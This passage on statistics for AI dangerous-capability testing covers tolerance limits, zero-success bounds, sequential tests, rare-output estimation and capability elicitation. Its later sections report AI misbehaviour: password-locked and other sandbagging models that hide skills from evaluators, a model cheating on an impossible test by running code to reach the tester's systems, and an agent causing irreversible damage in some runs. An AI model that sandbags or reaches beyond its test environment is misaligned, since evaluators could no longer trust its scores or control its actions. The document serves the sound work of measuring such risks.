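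Hoffman and Kringle's method, which Jhilal and colleagues also used, replaces the estimated variance with an upper confidence limit for it, because the four series may be unusually similar by chance. At 95% confidence, the method multiplies the part of the variance estimated from the series averages by about 8.5. The original method gives a two-sided interval. A one-sided adaptation, with 1.645 in place of 1.96, puts the limit in the invented example at about 58.5%. Francq and colleagues extended the method to more complicated designs, such as several graders within each series. Their version does not inflate the uncertainty in the average, and a similar one-sided adaptation of it gives about 57%.

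Mee's limit is lower than the others because it uses 4.6 degrees of freedom. That number describes the typical error in the estimated spread well enough, but a 95% confidence level depends on the rare cases in which the estimate is much too small. Those cases depend almost entirely on the four series averages, which have only 3 degrees of freedom. Under Krishnamoorthy and Mathew's method, a limit of 55% has a confidence of about 91%.

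The choice of method would matter less with more series. Jhilal and colleagues had two results from each of 14 series, and the widths of their intervals differed by only about 3% between methods. In the invented example, the distance from the average to the limit is 14 points with one method and almost 17 with another. The limit exceeds 50% with every method, so the verdict is the same.

### The case for each limit

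The right limit depends partly on what the claim means. The developer claimed that the next run has at least a 95% probability of scoring below 50%. If this is a prediction, made with a method whose predictions come true 95% of the time, the developer needs the β-expectation limit, which already includes the uncertainty in the average and the spread. But the claim could also mean that at least 95% of this system's runs score below 50%. That is either true or false of the system, and a developer who wants to be confident that it is true needs a β-content limit.

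The β-expectation limit has the advantage of requiring fewer runs. With the same average and spread, 12 series of one run would lower the β-content limit only to 50.9%, and the developer would need 17 such series to get it below 50%. With the original four series of three runs, the system could have passed only if its average had been about 33% or lower, or 36% by Mee's method. A developer could reasonably object that a system whose estimated 95th percentile is 46.9% should not fail because of a limit of 58%, when most of the gap comes from having too little data.

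*Prospective ICH Q2(R2)-Aligned Total-Error Validation of Label-Free Untargeted Proteomics* based acceptance on β-expectation intervals with about as much data (four series of three results at most concentrations). The researchers calculated ν in the same way but never let it fall below 3. Their β-content intervals also met the limits, so using those instead would not have changed the result.

The argument for the β-content limit is that errors in the limit do not average out for a single system. A laboratory that validates hundreds of methods will have some intervals that are too narrow and others too wide, so its overall error rate will be about right. But a developer's limit that is too low stays too low for every later run of that system. Many people may use the system, and those at risk from a wrong decision took no part in the test. Boulanger and colleagues could tolerate wrong rejections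 of a laboratory method because they only make extra work. The same reasoning supports a strict rule here, since a wrong pass may harm other people, while a wrong failure takes up the developer's time and money.

Francq and colleagues consider β-content intervals the better approach, especially when there are few data, because they include a confidence level. *Tolerance interval testing for assessing accuracy and precision simultaneously* describes a β-content interval that USP guidance recommends for judging bias and spread together in pharmaceutical validation. The article also shows how to calculate the number of measurements needed for a given chance of passing. A developer should do this calculation before choosing the stricter rule.

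Choosing between the two limits amounts to choosing a confidence level. With 12 independent runs, the β-expectation limit is too low 36% of the time, so it is the same as a β-content limit with 64% confidence. In some of Francq and colleagues' simulations, intervals with 60% confidence came very close to β-expectation intervals. A developer could also choose 80% or 90%, but has to set the level along with L, because the invented scores pass at one level and fail at another.

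### Limits without a bell curve

All the limits so far assume that the scores follow a bell curve. Twelve scores from four series are hardly enough to confirm this, and the assumption matters most at the high end, where the limit lies. A simpler method uses the highest observed score as the limit and makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

Suppose a developer makes N runs and then one more. If the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, each of the N + 1 runs is equally likely to be the highest. The chance that the last run exceeds all the others is therefore 1/(N + 1), or less if ties are possible. With N = 19 this is at most 5%, so the highest score in 19 runs is a 95% β-expectation limit. The system passes if all 19 scores are below L.

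For a β-content limit, the developer needs enough runs to make it unlikely that all of them miss the top 5% of scores. Each run misses it with probability 0.95, so the confidence is

γ = 1 − 0.95^N.

Setting γ to 95% gives N = 58.4. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* rounds this down to 58, for which the confidence is 94.9%, but notes that engineers use 59. The highest score in 59 runs is an upper limit for at least 95% of future runs, with 95% confidence. To allow one run at or above L, the developer can use the second-highest score instead, but then needs 93 runs.

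The number of runs needed does not depend on the shape of the distribution, but the limit can vary widely between samples. The same paper describes a simulation of 1,000 samples, each with 58 values from a strongly skewed distribution whose 95th percentile was 27.7. The highest value exceeded this percentile in 949 samples, almost exactly as the formula predicts, but the highest values ranged from 22.6 to 132.3. Some samples would have failed even a limit of 50, which is generous for this distribution.

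A system passes either rule only if all its test runs score below 50%. If 99.4% of the invented system's runs score below 50%, it would pass the 19-run rule about 89% of the time and the 59-run rule about 69% of the time. A system with exactly 95% of its runs below 50% would pass the 19-run rule 38% of the time and the 59-run rule 5% of the time.

The runs have to be exchangeable with the next one, but three runs from the same week share a shift that a run in a new week does not. The highest invented score is 57 tasks, or 47.5%. If the 12 runs were independent, the next run would have a 1 in 13 chance of exceeding it. Because the runs come from four series, the chance could be as high as 1 in 5, if all the runs in a series had the same score. To use the 59-run rule for a claim about a future series, a developer would need 59 series. At one series a week, this would take more than a year,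 and the developer would probably have replaced the system by then.

The rule is more practical when set-ups are quick to create. A developer that can reinstall the software and move to another server automatically might complete several series a day, but it would have to check that these set-ups vary as much as those of future tests. A developer limited to a dozen series has no good alternative to assuming a shape for the distribution. A bell curve is at least plausible for scores near 41%, but it fails when a system solves almost nothing.

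### Where such limits already decide

Nuclear engineers use these limits to decide whether a reactor is safe to operate. They cannot test it by repeatedly causing accidents, so they simulate accidents with a computer program. The analyst draws a random value for each uncertain input, such as a material property, runs the program, and records an output that must stay below a technical limit.

*Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* states the one-sided rule for a distribution of unknown shape. If the highest output of the required number of runs is below the technical limit, the system is safe "at the level" of the chosen confidence and share, such as 95% and 95%. The paper distinguishes this from conservative analysis, in which engineers study one unfavourable case and argue that every real case must be better. But it can be impossible to tell in advance which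 of two cases is worse. A developer has the same problem when choosing the set-up that brings out an AI system's greatest capability.

A pass with both the share and the confidence at 95% still leaves room for rare events above the technical limit, L. The paper recommends stricter levels, while acknowledging that they require much more testing. At 99% for both, for example, using the highest value as the tolerance limit takes about 459 runs. In an AI test, a run above L is only a high score, but a developer might still want a stricter level if L leaves little margin before real harm.

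The paper also warns against testing related outputs separately. A reactor may have to stay below limits on both temperature and pressure, and an analyst who checks each alone may wrongly conclude that the reactor is safe. AI developers usually run several dangerous-capability tests. A system with a 95% chance of scoring below the limit on each of five independent tests has only a 77% chance of staying below all five limits. A developer who wants 95% for the whole set needs about 99% on each test.

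The runs must be independent, which is easier to ensure in the nuclear case because the analyst draws the inputs independently for every run and the same inputs always produce the same output. An AI developer cannot draw next month's server load or software faults from a known distribution. It can only sample the conditions that occur during testing, which is why the number of series it runs matters so much.

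Krishnamoorthy and Mathew describe a precedent from workplace safety, in which an employer measures each worker's exposure to a contaminant several times. If the upper tolerance limit is below the permitted level, most future exposures are probably below that level too, and the employer might reduce or stop monitoring until the process changes. Capability tests also use a one-sided limit and produce results in groups. A new version of an AI system would similarly be a reason to resume testing.

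The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health applies similar reasoning to instruments that measure exposure. *The Symmetric-Range Accuracy under a One-Way Random Model* (Krishnamoorthy and Mathew, 2013) describes the agency's criterion, which uses the range around the true concentration that contains 95% of an instrument's readings. The 95% upper confidence limit for the size of that range must be no more than 25% of the true concentration. Like a β-content limit, this criterion requires confidence about a share of future results, but it also includes the instrument's bias, which the developer cannot estimate from its 12 runs.

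## When successes are few or absent

A bell curve describes scores near 41% reasonably well, but not scores near zero. Suppose the developer in the invented example also has 60 much harder tasks, such as exploiting software flaws that nobody has reported yet. The developer wants to claim that the system succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts. The system tries each task five times and fails all 300 attempts.

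When every attempt fails, the results have a standard deviation of zero, so the bell-curve formulas give an upper limit of exactly 0%, even after only ten attempts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows the problem on a real test with 20 questions about using tools. Some of the usual intervals had zero width, and others extended beyond the possible range of 0% to 100%.

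A single success makes the error harder to notice. With one success in 300 attempts, the usual formula gives an upper limit of 0.33% + 1.645 × 0.33% ≈ 0.88%, so the system passes when it should fail, because the correct limit is 1.57%. The usual limit is too low because the formula estimates the spread from the number of successes. When that number is too small by chance, the estimated spread is too small as well.

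In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of tests with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over all rates from 0% to 100%, and the intervals do much worse when successes are rare. A system with a true rate of 1% has no successes in 100 attempts about 37% of the time, and the interval then always excludes the true rate.

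### The exact limit

The binomial distribution gives the chance of each possible number of successes in n independent attempts. After k successes, the exact 95% upper limit is the rate p at which

Pr(k or fewer successes in n attempts) = 5%.

At any higher rate, a result this low would be even less likely. When k is zero, the left side is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the limit is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this "rule of three" to a medical paper from 1983. A developer needs 299 independent attempts without a success to support a success rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The 59-run rule uses the same formula for a rate below 5%.

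| Successes | Upper limit after 300 attempts | Attempts needed for a limit below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.57% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.08% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.56% | 773 |

The developer has to choose a row before testing. Allowing no successes keeps the test short but fails many systems that meet the requirement. A system that succeeds in 0.1% of attempts, a tenth of the permitted rate, would fail the 299-attempt test 26% of the time. Allowing one success in 473 attempts reduces this to 8%.

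Bowyer and colleagues generally prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval because the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary. With no successes, the one-sided Wilson limit falls below 1% after 268 failures. But a system with a success rate of exactly 1% would pass that test 6.8% of the time, which is more than the 5% the developer promised. For a release decision, it is probably worth running the 31 more attempts that the exact interval requires to stay within 5%.

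### The chance that the next attempt succeeds

The 95% confidence in a limit of 1% refers to the method, since a system with a success rate of 1% or more would fail 299 times in a row at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the true rate is below 1%. The limit also does not mean that the next attempt has a 1% chance of success.

To get a probability for the next attempt, the developer needs a prior, which is an assumption about how likely each success rate was before the test. Bowyer and colleagues use a prior that treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After k successes in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is then (k + 1)/(n + 2). Other priors give very different answers for the same 300 failures:

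| Assumption before the test | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|
| All rates are equally likely | 0.33% |
| Rates near 0% and 100% are more likely (the Jeffreys prior) | 0.17% |
| The system has a 50% chance of being completely incapable; otherwise all rates are equally likely | 0.001% |

The 300 failures do not show which assumption is right. A developer that reports a probability for the next attempt should therefore also report the prior it used, and preferably the probabilities under one or two other priors.

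As with whole runs, if 301 attempts are exchangeable, the chance that only the last one succeeds is at most 1 in 301. This bound needs no prior, but it is a probability calculated before testing begins. Once the developer has seen 300 failures, the chance that the next attempt will succeed depends on the prior.

### Five attempts at the same task

The exact limit treats the 300 attempts as independent, but they cover only 60 tasks. A system that has failed a task once will probably fail it again, so four more failures at that task are weaker evidence than failures at four new tasks.

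Kaur corrects for this with the design effect, a formula from survey statistics. If m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With five attempts per task and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 300 attempts are then equivalent to about 100 independent ones, and the upper limit on the success rate is 3% instead of 1%. With a correlation of 0.8, roughly the value for the 120 easier tasks, they are equivalent to about 71 independent attempts, and the limit is 4.1%.

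The correction matters only if the developer makes a claim about tasks of this kind in general. For a claim about these 60 tasks, the 1% limit still holds as long as chance affects each attempt independently. If some tasks are easier than others, the chance that all 300 attempts fail is lower than if every task had the average success rate, so the limit is conservative. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, studies the harder problem of when tests on part of a family of tasks can support a guarantee about the whole family.

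The design effect was made for variances, and Kaur calls its use with the binomial formula a heuristic. The beta-binomial model is more principled. It assumes that each task has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which is a flexible family of curves between 0% and 100%. If the average rate is μ and the correlation is 0.5, the chance that all five attempts at a task fail is

(1 − μ)(1 − μ/2)(1 − μ/3)(1 − μ/4)(1 − μ/5).

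The second failure at a task therefore counts about half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. Five failures at one task count as about 2.3 independent failures, so the 300 attempts count as about 137 and the upper limit is 2.2%. The design effect gives too high a limit here, but both limits are more than twice the 1% that the developer wanted to claim.

A mixed model like the one NIST used is another option, and it can also include shifts between series. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with groups of related questions, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping had the right coverage at every sample size.

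However, no statistical model can estimate the correlation from 300 failures, because the results have no variation to divide between tasks and attempts. The developer has to take a value from easier tasks or more capable systems, which may not apply. Without a credible value, the safe choice is to count each task once. Sixty failed tasks give an upper limit of 4.9% on the success rate, so a developer that wants to make a general claim below 1% should try 299 different tasks once each.

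Repeated attempts can still show whether a system sometimes succeeds at a particular task. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes an agent that caused irreversible damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task and completed the task properly in the other 27. A single run would have missed the problem 84% of the time, and five runs about 43% of the time.

Published results often lack the information needed for these corrections. Kaur discusses Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which the model gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response. In a preliminary review of nine such reports from leading developers, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of both harmful outcomes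 and trials.

Missing attempts can matter as much as correlated ones. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) examined whether coding agents' solutions would still pass their checks under an offline policy. None of the 281 solutions that the researchers could evaluate lost its pass. The upper limit on the loss rate would be 1.1% if the solutions were independent, but they came from only 110 tasks. Another 31 solutions could not be evaluated, and counting just 11 of them as losses raised the weighted loss rate to 3.9%, above the preset 3% threshold. The paper concludes that its result gives no assurance of safety.

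### Testing for absence

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi observe in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* that evaluators often show that a model can do something but rarely give rigorous evidence that it cannot. They use a one-sided test for absence. The tester starts by assuming that the success rate is at least some threshold p₀, and concludes that it is lower only if so few successes would be improbable at a rate of p₀.

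A test with too few trials cannot show that a system's success rate is below the threshold, even if every attempt fails. Ten failures in ten attempts give an upper limit of 26% on the success rate. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published data and found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities used too few trials to support the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Those systems may still lack the capabilities, but the tests were too small to show it.

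Larger tests cost more, so it helps to stop as soon as the result is certain. A 299-attempt test that allows no successes can end at the first success, because the system can no longer pass. A system that succeeds in 10% of attempts would fail the test after about ten attempts on average. *Early Detection of Treatments Side Effect* (2024) proves that, in a similar test for vaccine side effects, stopping once the count exceeds its critical value does not change the error rates.

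Stopping early to pass a system is riskier. Suppose a developer sees one success in 299 attempts, continues to 473 hoping for no more, and then continues to 628 if it sees a second. Each test alone has a 5% error rate. But a system with a true success rate of exactly 1% would have a 7.6% chance of passing by the second test and a 9.3% chance by the third, and the chance would keep rising if the developer went on.

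Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's solution is the sequential probability ratio test, developed by Abraham Wald in the 1940s. The tester chooses a second rate p₁, low enough that a system with that rate ought to pass, and keeps a running total of the evidence. *agent-risk* (2026) uses the same kind of score to assess changes to AI agents. For a capability test, the tester

- adds log[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)] after each failure;
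- adds log(p₁/p₀), a negative number, after each success;
- passes the system when the total reaches log(1/0.05), or about 3.0.

With p₀ = 1% and p₁ = 0.1%, each failed attempt adds 0.009 to the total and each success subtracts 2.3, which cancels about 254 failed attempts. The tester can check the total after every attempt without raising the chance of a wrong pass above 5%. If the tester also fails the system when the total drops below −2.3, a system with a success rate of 0.1% has at most a 10% chance of failing the test.

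In the sequential test, a system that never succeeds would pass after 332 attempts, 30% fewer than the 473 needed in a fixed test with similar error rates. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is truly absent. *A Modified Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (2018) reports savings of 20% to 30% for ordinary experiments with a 5% error rate when the effect under study does not exist. However, a strict fixed test that allows no successes takes only 299 attempts, so the sequential test is most useful for a developer that wants to be able to pass a system despite an occasional success.

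A developer that fixes each problem it finds may also want to know how many kinds remain. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a new type of failure. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. The paper's limit remains valid however often the developer checks it. On records of real coding sessions, it was lower than a standard estimate corrected for repeated checking. But it covers only new types of failure, so it could be close to zero even if a known dangerous ability were common.

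### How far a clean result can change a belief

Kaur takes a different approach to zero successes and calculates how much they should change someone's opinion. Suppose an observer is undecided between two possibilities: the system produces harmful output at an unacceptable rate p_u, or at an acceptable rate p_s. After n independent failures, the observer should multiply the odds of the unacceptable rate by

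[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]ⁿ.

Kaur usually sets p_s at half of p_u, because developers often claim to have halved a harm rate. If the observer starts with even odds and p_u is 1%, a clean result on AdvBench, a common set of 520 harmful requests, reduces the probability of the unacceptable rate from 50% to 7%. If p_u is 0.1%, the probability falls only to 44%, since a system with either rate would often produce a clean result.

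The table gives the number of independent trials that a clean result needs for three purposes.

| Purpose | p_u = 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the unacceptable rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Put the 95% upper limit below p_u | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Reduce the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The last row is for an observer who starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one.

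From this Kaur derives a rate below which no practical benchmark is large enough. If 100,000 trials is the practical maximum, a clean result cannot halve the odds that the system is unacceptable when the unacceptable rate is below about 1 in 72,000. For rarer dangers, Kaur recommends using other evidence instead of larger benchmarks. The boundary depends on the rate assumed for an acceptable system. If that rate were zero, the two possibilities would be easier to tell apart and the boundary would be about 1 in 144,000.

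Kaur then compared eight evaluation suites with these requirements. Seven have at least 299 items, enough to put the upper limit below 1%. None has the 2,995 items needed for 0.1%, as the largest has 2,100. The suites are less adequate for comparing two models. If one model has a harm rate of 1% and another has half that, the suites would detect the difference only 15% to 59% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

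Kaur acknowledges that the audit has limits. It uses assumed harm rates and suite sizes, not new test results. The suites also measure different things. XSTest includes safe requests that models wrongly refuse, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Most of the others contain requests that a model should refuse, so a clean result may show that the model refuses to help, not that it can't. A capability test needs the same number of trials, but its developer would first have to make sure that the system was really trying.

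All the figures assume independent trials, a fixed scoring rule and test items that resemble real use. The last assumption is doubtful. Kaur compared AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 requests from real users and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the users' requests. But most of those users were presumably not attackers, so the comparison does not measure how closely the suites match real attacks.

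A better testing procedure can achieve more than a larger benchmark. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an expert team would get harmful output from 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails once, the odds that the system is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were, the same effect as about 4,400 clean prompts when p_u is 0.1%. These percentages are invented, and a real team would have to measure its success rate on a system known to have the capability. The whole campaign counts as one trial, because 100 prompts are not independent attempts if the team adapts each one to the last reply.

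### Estimating rates too low to observe

Developers can avoid some of these limits with language models, because they can see the probabilities a model assigns as well as the answer it gives. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict harmful outputs that never appeared in testing. For a given request, they calculate the probability that the model would write a particular harmful sentence, such as one explaining how to make chlorine gas. This works even when the probability is far too low for the sentence to turn up in a sample.

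They do this for several hundred requests and keep the ten highest probabilities. After a suitable transformation, these tend to lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests. They extend the line to forecast the highest probability among many more requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

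A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision. Across all tests of this kind, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The forecasts also depend on future requests resembling the tested ones, but attackers change their requests when an attempt fails. For a hacking task, there is no single sentence whose probability the developer could calculate, because there are countless ways to break into a network. Jones and colleagues got accurate forecasts in a smaller experiment that estimated the probabilities by repeated sampling, but a developer would need many attempts at each task to do the same.

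In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use fewer samples to estimate how often a model gives rare harmful answers. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, and sample from it. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version, so an answer counts for less the more the alteration raised its probability. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model directly. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

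Their direct sampling also shows that a single answer per request can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when sampled once per request, but to 74% of them at least once when sampled 10,000 times per request.

For a dangerous-capability test, the developer would need a version of the model altered to solve hard tasks more often, which is probably much harder to make than one that refuses less. The exact binomial limit needs a lot of data, but it is still more dependable for such tests.

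### Many attempts by many people

Even a correct limit on the success rate per attempt says little about risk until someone estimates how many attempts there will be. At a rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A hundred attempts is not many for an attacker who can automate them, or for a system with millions of users.

When all n attempts fail, the exact upper limit on the success rate is the rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who also made n attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The true rate may be much lower, but the test cannot rule out one this high. With a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, 300 failures and no successes imply a 25% chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts and a 50% chance in the next 300.

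A developer could instead start from the acceptable risk. Suppose it wants to be 95% confident that 100 attempts have at most a 5% chance of producing at least one success. It must then show that the success rate per attempt is below about 0.05%, which requires 5,841 independent attempts, all of them failures.

As with best-of-five scores, the calculation changes if successes are concentrated in a few tasks. If the system always solves 1% of tasks and never solves the others, 100 attempts at one randomly chosen task have a 1% chance of producing at least one success. One attempt at each of 100 randomly chosen tasks still has a 63% chance. Attackers can usually choose their targets, and once they learn which kind the system can handle, they may succeed nearly every time.

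Attacks with several steps also depend on what happens after a failure. Evaluators sometimes test each step separately, starting the system from a prepared point where the earlier steps are already complete. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, work out what failures in such a test imply for a longer campaign. If each of k steps has a small chance p of success and an attacker makes B attempts in total, counting every try at a step as one attempt, the chance of completing the attack is roughly

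Bpᵏ if each failure sends the attacker back to the start;

(Bp)ᵏ/k! if the attacker keeps all progress.

The number of attempts the test results can cover depends heavily on whether the attacker keeps progress after a failure. In one example, an attack has four steps and the system fails all ten attempts at each one. The evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the attack is at most 1%. If every failure sends the attacker back to the start, the 40 failures support this claim for a campaign of up to 169 attempts. If the attacker keeps all progress, the same failures support it for only 10 attempts.

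A hacker who has stolen a password can often keep using it after a later step fails, so the lower number may be closer to reality. Both numbers depend on the assumption that the system's chance of completing a step is never higher in a real attack than from the prepared starting point, whatever it has learned along the way. The test does not check this assumption, which could be false if the attacker learns from failed attempts.

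## Checking whether the score reflects the capability

Scores can be consistent across runs and still be wrong. Suppose the invented system could solve many more of the 120 hacking tasks if it had better tools than the developer gives it. Every run would miss the same tasks, and increasing the number of runs from 12 to 12,000 would not correct the error. The upper limit of 49.1% allows for scatter between runs but not for this bias.

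A chemist looks for bias by measuring a reference material, spiking a sample with a known amount of the substance, or comparing the results with those of an independent procedure. ICH asks the laboratory to report either the difference between the average result and the true value or the percentage of the known amount recovered, along with a confidence interval.

What counts as the true value is less obvious for an AI system. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt is reasonable if it does not supply the skill itself. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. By this definition it is hard to show that a model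 lacks a capability, because somebody may later find a better prompt. The definition also excludes skills that only further training would bring out, which matter if attackers can train the model.

Weak tools make the developer's claim less useful, because an attacker may have better ones. The claim can still be true, because it specifies the tools and the computing budget.

### Systems that experts have studied at length

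The counterpart of a reference material would be an AI system that experts had spent a long time and a lot of money assessing. The developer would give this system the ordinary test and compare the score with the experts' figure for its ability.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case in which a model's score was far below its capability. In the first published results of a cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of memory flaw. With better scaffolding from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. If 71% is the true value for a single attempt, the original test recovered only 7% of the model's ability.

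Before Naptime, however, an expert might have certified the 5%. Barnett and Thiergart argue that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have brought out everything a system can do, so tests can establish a lower bound on its capabilities but not an upper one. An expert could therefore certify that a reference system solves at least 60% of the tasks, but could not give an upper limit as a chemist's certificate does. A test that scored this system at 52% would be at least 8 points too low, but no score could show that a test has no bias.

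The experts would also need to check that the successes were real, because a certificate based on scores alone could reflect cheating rather than skill. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found models cheating in its capability tests, and treats its count of detected attempts as a lower bound. In one case, a mistake in the set-up had made a hacking test impossible to solve, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems.

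### Systems trained to hide a skill

A closer counterpart to spiking is to take a model with a measured skill and train it to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. The score with the password serves as the known content. Researchers can then try to recover the skill without the password, and the share they recover corresponds to the percentage a chemist recovers from a spiked sample.

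Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker model on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and critiques of faulty code unless they were given a password. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) often recovered most of the hidden programming and mathematical skill from a single good demonstration. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information than a full solution. On code critiques, fine-tuning on the reference answers never raised the models' score without the password to their score with it.

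The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Demonstrations from a weaker model raised the scores above that model's own level but left them below the true value, however many the researchers used. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, recovered most of the skill when the researchers could recognise good answers and had passable examples to start from. This is more encouraging for hacking tasks, where a program can usually check whether an attack worked, than for biology, where checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory.

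Later experiments suggest that recovery depends heavily on the model and on how it came to hide the skill. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that alters a model's internal activity. The method recovered 99% and 94% of the hidden performance in two versions of Mistral-7B, but 44% in Gemma-2-9B.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares several methods on four altered Mistral models. Two had a password, and the other two were "circuit-broken", meaning that training had disrupted their internal activity on certain topics. The table gives each method's accuracy. "Instruct" models have been trained to follow instructions, unlike "base" models.

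| Method | Password, base | Password, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| The paper's own intervention | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

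Worked examples did about twice as well as fine-tuning on the base model with a password, but only about half as well on the circuit-broken base model. A tester who used only one method would have badly underestimated one of the two models. Fine-tuning results also varied between trials. The 28.2% is an average of five trials with a spread of ±17.1 points, far more than the 3.6 points between the invented system's runs. A developer whose test includes fine-tuning should therefore repeat the training in each series, or the test will appear much more precise than it is.

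In these experiments the researchers knew that the models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people without that knowledge could detect sandbagging, the usual term for concealing a capability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which hid skills, and another team had to find those two. Using prompting, transcripts of the models' answers and measurements of internal activity, the testers classified one of the five models correctly. They wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two hiding skills. When they could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

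Training was much better at recovering hidden skill than at identifying which models were hiding it. In analysis that continued after the game, training on a single correct demonstration from the same test brought both models at least up to their true level on the tasks where they had been underperforming. Training on a different test did not recover the hidden skill of the model that hid only its hacking ability, and training models not to refuse requests recovered no hidden skill.

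Recovery sometimes exceeded 100%. The model that hid its hacking skill scored 13 points higher with its password, but a demonstration raised its score by about 35 points, a recovery of about 270%. In chemistry, such a figure would suggest that something other than the added substance was producing a signal. Here, the demonstration may have taught the model something new, or the password may not have unlocked everything the model could do. Either way, the known value was less certain than it looked. Demonstrations also raised some scores of harmless models by 10 points, so a standard test can underestimate a model's capability even when the model is hiding nothing.

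Taylor and colleagues caution that models whose capabilities are locked behind a password may be easier to unlock than systems that underperform in pursuit of their own goals. They also say that ten models, five of them from a practice game, are too few to estimate how often a method works.

### Trials with people

A laboratory's independent procedure should ideally use a different measurement principle, and ICH asks the laboratory to report the procedure's accuracy. For a dangerous capability, a trial with human participants could serve as the independent procedure. One group attempts a task with the AI system and another attempts it without, and the difference between their results measures how much the system helps.

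The two studies CSIS cites, one on writing virus protocols and the other on laboratory work, reached different results. Both may be right, but a benchmark score could not match both results.

Human trials are also imprecise. Suppose 153 people, the number in the laboratory trial, split into two equal groups and about 30% of each group succeeds. The 95% margin of error for the difference would be about 15 points in either direction, so a trial of this size could easily miss an effect of 8 points. Narrowing the margin to 4 points would take about 2,000 people.

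The trial's results are also in different units from benchmark scores, so a developer would need to run both on several systems, as it would to derive L. If one system scored low on the benchmark but helped people a lot in the trial, the benchmark would be missing something important. For hacking, the developer could get results in the same units by asking skilled hackers to attempt the same 120 tasks with the system and any tools they liked. It would need a second group working without the system, because the hackers could solve some of the tasks themselves.

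### What the accuracy profile would look like

An accuracy profile for a capability test would use reference systems of increasing ability where a laboratory uses samples of known concentration. The developer would run the test on each system in several series, calculate the bias, and add a tolerance limit for the error of the next run.

The figures in this table are invented. Each reference system has four series of three runs, with the same spread as in the earlier example, so the tolerance limit is always 8.1 points below the bias.

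| Known ability | Average score | Bias | Lower 95% limit for the error of the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | −2 | −10.1 |
| 40% | 35% | −5 | −13.1 |
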